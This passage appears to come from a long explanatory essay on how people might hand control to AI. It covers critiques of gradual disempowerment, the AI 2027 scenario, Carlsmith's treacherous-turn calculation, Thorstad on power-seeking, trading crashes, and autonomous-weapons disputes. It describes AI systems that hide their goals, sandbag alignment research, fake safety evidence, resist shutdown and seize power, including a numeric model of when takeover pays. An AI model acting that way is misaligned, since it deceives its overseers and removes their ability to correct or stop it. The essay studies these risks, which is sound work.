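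Readers of the post offered a simpler explanation, that people heard a short summary and found it unlikely. One asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that workers care about relatives who can't work, and added that societies have also killed such people. Such care doesn't depend on usefulness, so the paper's account of why institutions serve people is incomplete. But it can protect people only while those who care still have resources to give or a say in who gets them. Another reader wanted detailed examples of how the abstract arguments might play out, as did the critic.

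### Whether an aligned AI would warn people

The critic also argues, much as Carl Shulman did in reply to Critch, that if alignment succeeded, truthful AI assistants would tell the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies that they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably agree to prevent it. The critic finds no concrete example in the paper of a trade-off that would lead these leaders to accept permanently losing power.

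*Shell games and flinches* replies that nobody will receive an AI that represents only them. Companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and by then they will have relied on weaker AI for years and may care less about ordinary people. Even if the technical problem is solved, the question of whom the AI is aligned to remains open. The paper accepts that better thinking by AI might resolve this question.

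The critic then tries to make the strongest case for the other side, imagining about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they keep most of the value they produce for worthless aims of their own. In this scenario, businesses that use these systems still beat those that don't. People want to feel good about what they're doing, so they come to believe that an AI system's projects are as worthwhile as a human's, or that caring about the next twenty years is old-fashioned. They prefer AI products that play down the risk, and companies stop selling ones that don't. Careful studies show that the popular products are unreliable about the future, and people take the studies as an attack on their way of life.

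Governments can't easily agree to stop either. For one country to trust a treaty, its AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the other country's AI, and the other country won't allow that until somebody has inspected the first country's AI.

This reconstruction is a much clearer case of takeover by consent than the paper itself. The AI systems have bad goals and end up with most of the power, and the evidence is public. People hand over authority openly because they benefit and have persuaded themselves not to mind. But the story requires misaligned AI and a great many people who give up the truth for flattery. The critic ended up finding it coherent but still not very likely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die off, and the critic doesn't expect them to die off here. The critic also expects fewer people to hold power than in the story, which would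 make agreement easier.

The critic also found a version with fully aligned AI systems more convincing than expected. In it, companies can build truthful AI but don't offer it because it makes them look bad, and they deceive themselves about this. People could then go without a warning even though no AI system was hiding anything from them. The critic still doubted that this was a large threat, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and employees of AI companies would want honest advice for themselves.

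### Whether a slow loss leaves time to react

The critic thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A gradual loss of control would be visible in its early stages, whereas a sudden takeover would allow no second attempt. Once the loss begins, people will understand the problem better and have capable AI to help. The critic also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for years, because millions of AIs would be researching alignment during that time. If they were aligned well enough to want to help, they would soon improve alignment further. If they weren't, they would make little progress or might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be the familiar one of AI that hides its goals.

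Mowshowitz answers that "gradual" means slow only compared with a takeover that lasts days. He cites a summary of the paper in which the change takes five to ten years, and he thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner. Some steps would also be irreversible, such as releasing a very capable model that anyone can copy. He likes the idea of asking an aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment, and considers it much safer than asking an unaligned one to solve alignment, but he doesn't want it to be the main plan. The post about shell games also warns that a gradual loss of influence makes coups more likely along the way, so waiting may be less safe than it seems.

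Time to react is useful only if institutions can still act when it runs out. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when it can no longer realistically be reversed. In the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to model how that could happen. Sahoo assumes that AI systems choose which problems get attention and favour visible crises. In the model, governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, the experts leave, and officials lose the skill to judge what the AI recommends. Delegating more then looks sensible, which erodes their skill further.

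In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. The usual remedies, such as formal procedures for challenging an AI decision and a minimum level of attention for important problems, extend this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo concludes that they only delay the outcome, because they depend on the same skills that are disappearing.

The number of years comes from a simulation of institutions that don't exist yet, so it depends on assumptions about how fast skills fade and whether anyone rebuilds them. A much simpler calculation, which is not Sahoo's, shows how much the second assumption matters. If a ministry starts with 100 units of skill and loses 4% of what remains each year, it falls below 50 after 17 years. Slowing the loss to 2.3% only delays this until about year 30. But if the ministry still loses 4% and trains enough new people to add 3 units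 every year, its skill settles at 75 and never falls below 50.

Sahoo's conclusion therefore holds if the training budget disappears along with the skills, but not if someone protects it. Sahoo accepts this in proposing constitutional protection for prevention budgets, which only a supermajority could change. People would also have to deliberate on some high-impact decisions themselves, even when AI would decide better, so that they keep the ability. These measures would slow government, and a state that adopted them would still have to compete with states that didn't.

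## AI 2027: an AI that hides its goals and is then given authority

The scenarios so far try to show that people could lose control without any AI system lying about its goals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that does lie, and that then receives authority over research, government advice, the economy and the military. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who imagined the automated battery company, rewrote the text in a livelier style. They meant it as a forecast, not a recommendation. Since the lies are part of the plot, a reader can take them out and ask which handovers would happen anyway.

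### What people hand over

OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research because it is racing against American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. By June 2027, most of its human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. The system doing the work, Agent-3, flatters its users and covers up failures. This behavior becomes rarer during training, but the safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

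Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and it wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It knows that OpenBrain wants something else, so it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and holds back the alignment research that might expose it. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

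| When | What people hand over | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2027 | Most AI research, and some company strategy, to Agent-3 | They have looked, but the tests are inconclusive and they go on |
| September 2027 | Much of the company's daily operation, and its cybersecurity, to Agent-4 | They are deceived |
| October 2027 | Continued research by Agent-4, including the design of Agent-5 | They are warned and go on |
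| November 2027 | More freedom for Agent-5 in running data centres, developing products, lobbying and helping the military | They are deceived by faked safety evidence |
| December 2027 | Advice to Congress, the cabinet and military leaders | They are deceived, and ignore the few critics who warn them |
| 2028 | Much of the economy, including new industrial zones that Agent-5 plans | They are deceived, and have almost stopped questioning its recommendations |
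| 2028 | A growing military role, with people out of the loop | They are uneasy, but Agent-5 persuades them that China is building terrifying weapons |
| 2029 | Replacement of American and Chinese AI by a joint successor, Consensus-1 | They are deceived about whose interests it serves |

In 2030, Consensus-1 gets permission to build on land where people live. A few months later, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

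Lies explain only some of these decisions. Agent-5 easily wins more freedom in November because the committee that oversees OpenBrain decided a month earlier that things were probably fine, and because China is close behind. Officials who use Agent-5 come to depend on it, and those who refuse to use it lose to rivals who do. Before the public release, OpenBrain argues that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. This is true, but it doesn't address whether Agent-5's own goals are safe.

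### One vote, two endings

Two odd findings make the safety team suspicious of Agent-4. Adding random noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity, which work roughly like an EEG, suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The team writes a memo, a whistleblower leaks it, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

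In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. This is close to open delegation, although the evidence against Agent-4 is weak partly because it has been hiding its goals. The four members who vote to stop have heard the same case, so concealment alone doesn't decide the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch such a system. They say the story would be much more hopeful if AI systems still reasoned in readable English by then.

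In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then questions isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President transfers most of the computing power of five rival US companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. A country without computing power to reassign in this way would find it harder to slow down.

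People then hand over almost as much authority as in the race ending. The President asks Safer-3 for geopolitical advice, AI systems direct the building of factories and a robot army, and both sides' AIs steer a summit between America and China. By April 2028 the safety team can't keep up with the research, and AI systems have written most of the evidence that the newest model, Safer-4, is safe. If Safer-4 were misaligned, the team would find out too late. It turns out to be aligned, and this affects the outcome far more than how much power people give it.

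China's leaders do worse in this ending. They know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect their own model is similar, but they fear falling further behind and settle for a quick alignment method that seems likely to work. American diplomats later warn them that its successor, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and suggest tests. DeepCent-2 deceives the Chinese leaders by passing, perhaps because it has been running security in the data centres where the tests take place.

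Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their dates, but not their account of deception or delegation. In July 2025 they said their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was now a year and a half later. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians had been somewhat later. A slower timetable would leave more time for tests, but it would also give firms and ministries more time to become dependent on AI.

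*AI 2027* promised separate policy recommendations. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, apparently *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, on a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Development would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. The plan is meant to avoid the race, and leaves open what people would do if they stayed in it.

### The same story with a truthful AI

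If the AI systems had the same goals but answered every question truthfully, OpenBrain would almost certainly still hand its research to Agent-3. The staff already know that it flatters people and that their tests are inconclusive, and it has made their algorithms improve ten times faster. A truthful Agent-3 would tell them that it does what looks good to them, which is not always what is good. They would probably adjust its training and carry on, as they do with other problems.

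If asked, an honest Agent-4 would say that it was holding back alignment research and that Agent-5 would serve Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, proof of much the same thing is enough for OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down, and Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would need far less proof. If two of the six committee members who favoured Agent-4 changed their minds, the vote would be reversed. The argument about China would also be weaker, because a successor that works for Agent-4 gives America no lead.

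The committee would therefore probably refuse to let Agent-4 design Agent-5, but it might keep using Agent-4 for other work. A truthful AI with bad goals is much safer than a lying one, because staff can ask it each day what it has sabotaged. Continuing to use Agent-4 would be open delegation, and it might be sensible as long as people kept asking and could understand the answers.

In the scenario, Agent-4 doesn't fully know what it wants, because its goals are a tangle of drives and it can't tell which are its "real" goals. It could truthfully report its sabotage and still not know what it would do with control of a country. A system with the same drives that hadn't yet begun to plan would have nothing to confess, and the committee would again have to decide on inconclusive evidence.

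If OpenBrain somehow still ended up with a truthful but misaligned Agent-5, officials would probably consult it. They already listen to lobbyists whose interests they know, and they could ask Agent-5 whom a proposal would benefit. Businesses would have even less reason to refuse its help. As in the Production Web, a company that wants cheaper logistics would ask whether Agent-5 can provide them, and it could truthfully answer yes. Most of the harm from its other goals would fall on people outside the company.

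The military is the least likely to hand over control. A general would ask whether the weapons would always obey an order to stand down. If the answer were no, handing them over would make little sense even in an arms race, because they might attack the country they were meant to defend. But if the answer were "almost certainly, for the next few years", a general who believed that China had already automated its forces might accept the risk.

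Concealment therefore matters most when people let the AI design its successor and when they give it military authority, because these two handovers do the most to make the outcome irreversible. Without concealment, AI systems could still end up running much of the economy, but people would probably take longer to lose the practical ability to stop them.

### When hiding pays

In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to specify when it would be rational for an AI system to seek power against people's wishes. He starts with the system itself, which has to make and carry out plans, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It also has to care about results far enough in the future to have time to gain power and use it. A system that cares only about finishing some code in the next ten minutes has little reason to seize power.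 Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good AI manager or scientist needs the same abilities.

The system will try to seize power only if its best way of doing so looks better to it than its best way of behaving well. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. The money would be useful for almost anything she wants. But she may like her job, object to stealing, or dread being caught, and any of these might be enough to keep her honest.

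The same reasoning can lead an AI to behave well for years and then betray people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values continuing its present work at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. While people can easily switch the system off, that chance might be 10%, so an attempt has an expected value of 10 and the system keeps working. Once it runs the economy and much of the army, the chance might be 95%, which raises the expected value to 95, and it attempts a takeover. Its goals haven't changed, but the authority people gave it has made success more likely.

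This is the treacherous turn, which an early confession would prevent. Agent-4 likewise stays in its data centre because it will get to design Agent-5 if it looks aligned. By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still be able to shut it down.

The result would change if the system objected to killing so strongly that a successful takeover was worth only 60 to it. Even a 95% chance of success would then be worth 57, less than its present work. Developers could also reward honesty. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an amnesty in which any AI that admits to being misaligned receives a reward, such as its own data centre with free electricity. With the original numbers, a reward worth 70 would be worth more to the system than continued work or any attempt with less than a 70%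 chance of success, unless it expected better odds later. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break the promise, and that AI systems would foresee this and stay silent.

Carlsmith is much less sure that AI systems will have enough incentive to seize power than that they will be capable of planning to. He says the classic argument is about a system so strong that it could easily take over in many different ways. He describes a broader condition, "global vulnerability", in which people keep control only because AI systems choose not to take it or because people limit what they can do. Delegating the economy and the army to AI would help create this condition, even if no AI had tried to bring it about.

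### Whether a misaligned AI would seek power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that misaligned systems would seek power on the scale that takeover stories require. The claim that power would help with almost any goal doesn't imply that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and neither claim implies that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. More money would help Thorstad with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

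He also thinks the degree of misalignment matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. The known failures are much milder than a takeover and often come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests the keys opened. Language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right moral reasons. But that answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with power, because Agent-4 would have given the same one.

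Part of the case for expecting AI to seek power is mathematical. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, most ways of assigning rewards make it best for an agent to keep its options open. An agent that is shut down has no options left, so under most rewards it does best to avoid shutdown. For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is shutdown. There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in only six.

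Thorstad objects that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting method, most agents would prefer Dreamland to the world outside. So either the danger has an easy solution, or the counting is weak evidence of what agents will do.

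Thorstad doesn't discuss people who hand over power willingly, and much of his criticism doesn't apply to takeover by consent. The argument he criticizes, which he takes from Carlsmith, requires misaligned systems that seek power over people. But companies and governments could give power to systems that never sought it, as the firm at the start did when it let its purchasing system write its strategy.

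His point about the degree of misalignment still applies. An economy run by a system that slightly overvalued green tea would produce too much tea. Delegation explains how such a system could get authority, but not why its goals would be bad enough to cause a disaster. Critch tries to fill this gap with small losses that add up, which works only if nobody corrects them. A system that didn't care about power would also have less reason to resist when people wanted their authority back. Something else would have to stop them, such as dependence on the system or fear of a rival.

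### Control that passes before anyone notices

Alexander's 2023 post combines AI that hides its goals with ordinary delegation. Its title refers to the compute-centric framework, a report in which the researcher Tom Davidson forecast that AI would improve quickly but without a sudden jump. Alexander talked to people involved with the report, including Kokotajlo, and wrote several stories in which people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants.

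In one scenario, the assistants are only mostly aligned. Alexander gives three possible reasons why people put them in charge anyway: the assistants hide the problem, it appears only in unusual conditions, or people know about it and don't care. These are concealed, unexamined and open delegation, respectively. For example, one assistant might want people to feel pleasure and another might want their lives to have meaning. Both would be helpful in an office, and nobody would notice a difference. With enough power, the first might drug people and the second might fill their lives with ordeals.

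To explain why people might not care, Alexander compares the assistants to medieval serfs. Lords didn't think their serfs loved them, but expected them to keep working as long as the lords kept their side of the bargain and could crush a revolt. This is a good reason to employ a misaligned AI while people are stronger, but not once AI systems run the economy and perhaps the army. People could reach that point without making any single decision that looked reckless.

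Alexander also asks why people who saw this happening wouldn't stop making AI systems. He answers with an analogy to the European colonisation of North America, which resembles Clarke's comparison with New Zealand. A native leader who was losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his rivals then had to make a deal with the French, although both sides understood that Europeans threatened their independence. Similarly, the United States might use a few AI systems in important areas to get ahead of China, and China might do the same, with both leaving alignment for later. People would also be unsure which systems were misaligned, if any.

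In Astral Codex Ten's version, there doesn't have to be a moment when the AI systems turn on people. They might keep markets, courts and democracy to settle disputes among themselves, and people would then survive as a poor minority protected by the same laws. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working. One difficulty is that all copies of a model would probably share the same values. If three to ten companies each had a leading model, there might be only a few large blocs, which could make treaties with one another and wouldn't need laws that protect minorities.

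Alexander thought such a world would give people more warnings than a sudden takeover, and a chance to recover from their first few mistakes. But he expected the change to take perhaps three or four years, so people would have to act fast once they understood what was happening, or have a plan ready.

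## Decisions too fast for people: automated trading and weapons

Trading firms let computers make trading decisions long before anyone could ask an AI for military advice, because a computer can react to a new price within thousandths of a second and a person takes much longer. The firms knew they would no longer approve each trade, and the programs had no goals of their own to hide. When the programs failed, investigators could reconstruct the failure second by second. Trading is therefore one of the few fields that show what people do after giving up decisions for speed.

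### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

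A busy market usually has many buyers, so trading volume was a proxy for demand, but it was a poor one that afternoon. High-frequency firms, whose computers trade very quickly and seldom hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. After nine minutes they began selling them, and then they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the firms' trading among themselves raised that volume to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, although no new investor had appeared.

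The program sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. The same manager had sold a similar quantity before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, or under 250 a minute.

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated together. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to passages from the investigators' report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

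At the end of that fall, the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between what buyers offered and what sellers asked, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. This set off an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the price climbed more than 40 points, or about 4%, when trading resumed.

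No person ordered the pause, and nobody could have reacted in half a second. The pause gave traders and their computers time to enter new orders. CME Group (2010) credited it with starting the recovery and urged regulators to require similar pauses elsewhere. The company was praising its own product, but the timing supports its claim.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sell program kept running until 2:51. It therefore sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, faster than it had sold the first 35,000, while prices were rising. The instruction that had done great harm when buyers had withdrawn did very little after they returned.

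Chilton thought the crash had no single cause. Other long-term investors were also selling heavily, and manipulation by a human trader may have contributed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges included "spoofing" (placing orders with a plan to cancel them) shortly before the crash.

The five-second pause covered only the futures exchange. Individual shares had no shared safeguard, and some sold for a penny because no serious buyers were left. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

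### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, used a program called a router to send customers' orders to the exchanges. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had left a function in the router that it did not intend to use, and had broken that function in 2005 by moving a piece of code. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function, which could not detect when an order had been filled, so the router kept sending more orders.

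In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's automated trading system sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. The firm traded 397 million shares, was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and eventually lost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

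Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. This was unexamined delegation, because staff had the evidence but the firm had no adequate procedure for using it. Knight had nominal control throughout, because it owned the router and could switch it off, but it lacked effective control until somebody worked out what was going wrong.

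### How much authority people took back

Regulators left ordinary trading to machines but set limits, which other machines enforce. Under a plan that the SEC approved in 2012, exchanges refuse to trade a share at prices outside a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%.

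The SEC had also adopted the market access rule in 2010, which requires brokers to control the risks of orders before those orders reach an exchange. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the rule is meant to protect the broker, other traders and the wider financial system. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, with a penalty of $12 million. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check would probably have revealed the fault within seconds. Knight had reviewed its controls mainly by listing them and checking that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

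The circuit breakers had gaps too. On 24 August 2015, 21 of the 41 largest American companies fell by 10% or more, according to an SEC staff paper. But the market-wide breaker never went off, because the S&P 500 did not fall by 7%. The likely reason, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, is that in the opening minutes the index still used the previous day's price for shares that had not begun trading. Individual securities were halted 1,278 times that day, and trading in many of them was hard to restart, so the exchanges improved their reopening methods. When the pandemic caused larger and longer price swings in 2020, markets stayed open and kept functioning, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), a review by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body.

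People took back the power to stop the market, but programs still make most of the decisions in it. Even the halts are automatic, since a program triggers them when prices cross a threshold that people chose beforehand. A five-second pause mostly helps other computers, but a 15-minute pause restores some effective control because it gives people time to telephone one another, find the fault and shut down a router.

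Automated trading is closer to dependence than to takeover, because the programs still follow their owners' orders and their worst errors have been crude enough to notice. Limits that catch such errors would protect less against a system that learned to do harm while staying just inside them.

### A flash war

Critch describes a similar failure between two armed countries in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Each country uses AI to watch the other's weapons, to deter an attack. In version 1a of his Flash War, each system automatically responds to a perceived attack by destroying the enemy and its allies. A system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In version 1b, people watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate. One team receives false information from its system and follows its orders, with the same result.

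How much the people help depends on whether they can doubt the machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country's system has one chance in a thousand each year of reporting an attack that isn't happening. If both countries retaliate automatically, the chance of an accidental war within 50 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If people catch nine false alarms out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%, but if their orders and the shortage of time mean they catch only half, it is still nearly 5%. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, although he could not be certain. Critch's teams have public orders that discourage this kind of judgement.

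Better detection would make both versions less likely, and Critch agrees that one could call these wars accidents. But he thinks the arrangement is also a cause, because two distrustful countries are deterring threats with threats and have no way to calm a crisis. He expects a slower war to give peacemakers more chances, but he can also imagine one in which each side reluctantly keeps building more robots until nobody is left.

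The earlier example of honest AI systems that recommend instant retaliation comes from a commenter's version of this story, in which nobody malfunctions or lies. Once war breaks out, it moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the AI systems are still their best hope. The systems then fight until people are extinct or civilisation can't recover.

Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much to these systems, because he expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be at least decent at forecasting the danger. He thought bargaining between such systems could still fail and destroy both countries, but that leaders shouldn't be very surprised, because their AI would have given them calibrated forecasts. As in his reply about company boards, he assumed that leaders would listen when their own lives were at stake.

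The commenter was less sure. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if the leaders could take back control, they might not want to during a war, because an interruption could put them at a disadvantage. The commenter also thought leaders might need research on cooperation between AI systems, including realistic simulations, to learn whether a system handles conflict well.

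Knight's router shows that a firm can give authority to incompetent software even when its own survival is at risk. It doesn't refute Shulman's argument, because the router was a simple program that could not forecast anything. A weakness in his argument is that nobody could check the forecast that matters most, since there has never been a war between two nuclear powers run by AI. A forecaster of share prices, by contrast, can be tested for calibration over thousands of trading days. Leaders might also delegate openly, accepting a risk they had heard about, if they thought slower retaliation would invite an attack.

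### The rules for weapons and the pressure on them

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban such weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. A commander could arguably meet this standard by choosing the area and time of an attack and leaving the individual targets to the machine. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

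In April 2026 the US military approved new, unpublished guidance on how it chooses targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. At present a person starts each action. The planners who revised the guidance foresee systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. They think the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for ethical guidelines, but the guidance doesn't include any.

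A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The guidance concerns the future, so both statements can be true. But monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval, and it weakens further as the action speeds up. Knight's staff were also free to intervene, but they did not stop the trading in time to prevent heavy losses.

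The argument about adversaries resembles the reason Critch's boards cancelled their meetings. Preparations are also moving ahead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and Vincent (2026) reported on the next steps on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Governments have been more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it created no inspections. It would also permit version 1b of the Flash War, in which people make the decision. To rule that out, the two countries would also have to protect the time and independent information that people need to doubt an alarm.

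### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One AI supplier, Anthropic, has tried to withhold its model Claude from autonomous weapons. It was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March.

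Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon responds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, but the appeals court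 found that the other law doesn't. The government had shown the appeals court that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though the rest of the government may still buy it (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government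 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In this dispute, the AI's maker gave a warning like the one Critch's automated chief executive gives its board. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon has openly delegated the choice of targets to Claude. The Pentagon was defending its right to decide, and the dispute may be about more than the limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

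Anthropic worries about a weapon that makes mistakes, while the Pentagon worries about a model that refuses an order in battle. If the Pentagon responds by buying only models that never refuse, it removes one possible check on a mistaken order. The 17 former national security officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing argued that punishing a company for its safeguards will discourage others from building any.

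The dispute also shows that a system can be hard to remove. In March, after Hegseth's decision, Claude was still "deeply embedded in the military's systems", and the Pentagon was using it to support the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon has since begun removing it, so the delegation was reversible, but Hegseth's decision did not reverse it immediately.

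### What markets had that war may lack

The five-second pause worked because all trading in the E-Mini went through one exchange, which could stop every buyer and seller at once. In a war, no central body could do this, so each side would have to stop its own weapons and trust that the other had done the same. A commander who expected to lose ships or aircraft during the pause might refuse. The SEC could also examine Knight's code and emails afterwards and punish the firm, but no inspector has that power over two hostile nuclear states.

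Such states may be reluctant even to share information. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security work, advised caution in any American talks with China about AI and wanted negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared.

Money can repair much of the damage from a trading failure. The exchanges cancelled some trades in 2010, and Knight's loss fell mainly on Knight. Regulators and exchanges could also learn from one failure before the next, as the exchanges did after 2015 when they changed how trading restarts. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and a nuclear war might leave nobody to improve the rules.

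Unlike a trading firm, a country can sometimes arrange its forces so that it doesn't need to react quickly. A government with nuclear missiles on submarines could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so it can wait to find out whether a warning is true and gains little by letting a machine respond in seconds. The pressure to delegate is stronger in conventional fighting, for instance when a ship faces a swarm of drones and a minute's delay could sink it. A false alarm there would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear one, and governments could still prevent a wider war if the systems on both sides left them time to talk.

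## AI laboratories that delegate research to their own models

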